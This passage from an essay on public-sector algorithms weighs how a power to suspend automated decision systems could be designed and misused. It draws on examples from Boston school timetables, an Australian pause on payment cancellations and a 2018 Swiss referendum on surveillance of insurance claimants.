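A suspension power that is easy to use can block good systems as well as bad ones. Angry parents in Boston stopped new school start times that may have been fairer than the old ones. Wealthy opponents could also request repeated suspensions, and a company that had lost a contract might try to get its rival's product suspended.

The harm from a mistaken halt depends on what happens to people in the meantime. When Australia paused the cancellation of jobseekers' payments, they kept their income, so the main risk was paying some who did not qualify. A pause in the home-care algorithm could leave new applicants with no help at all. A good suspension rule would therefore specify in advance what replaces the halted system, such as the assessor's recorded judgement. For decisions that take something away from people, the rule could let an ombudsman order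 a halt of perhaps 60 days, which only a court could extend. No country seems to have tested this exact combination.

Voters could hold the power themselves, through a referendum on any system that affected enough people. But most voters do not claim benefits, and many may believe claimants cheat. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Swiss law did not adequately regulate the secret surveillance of a woman by her accident insurer. The Swiss parliament then passed a law that let social insurers use private detectives to watch people they suspected of fraud. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, but in November 2018 about 65 per cent of voters approved the law. A referendum would suit the general question of whether software should decide home-care claims at all, provided courts could still protect claimants from the majority.
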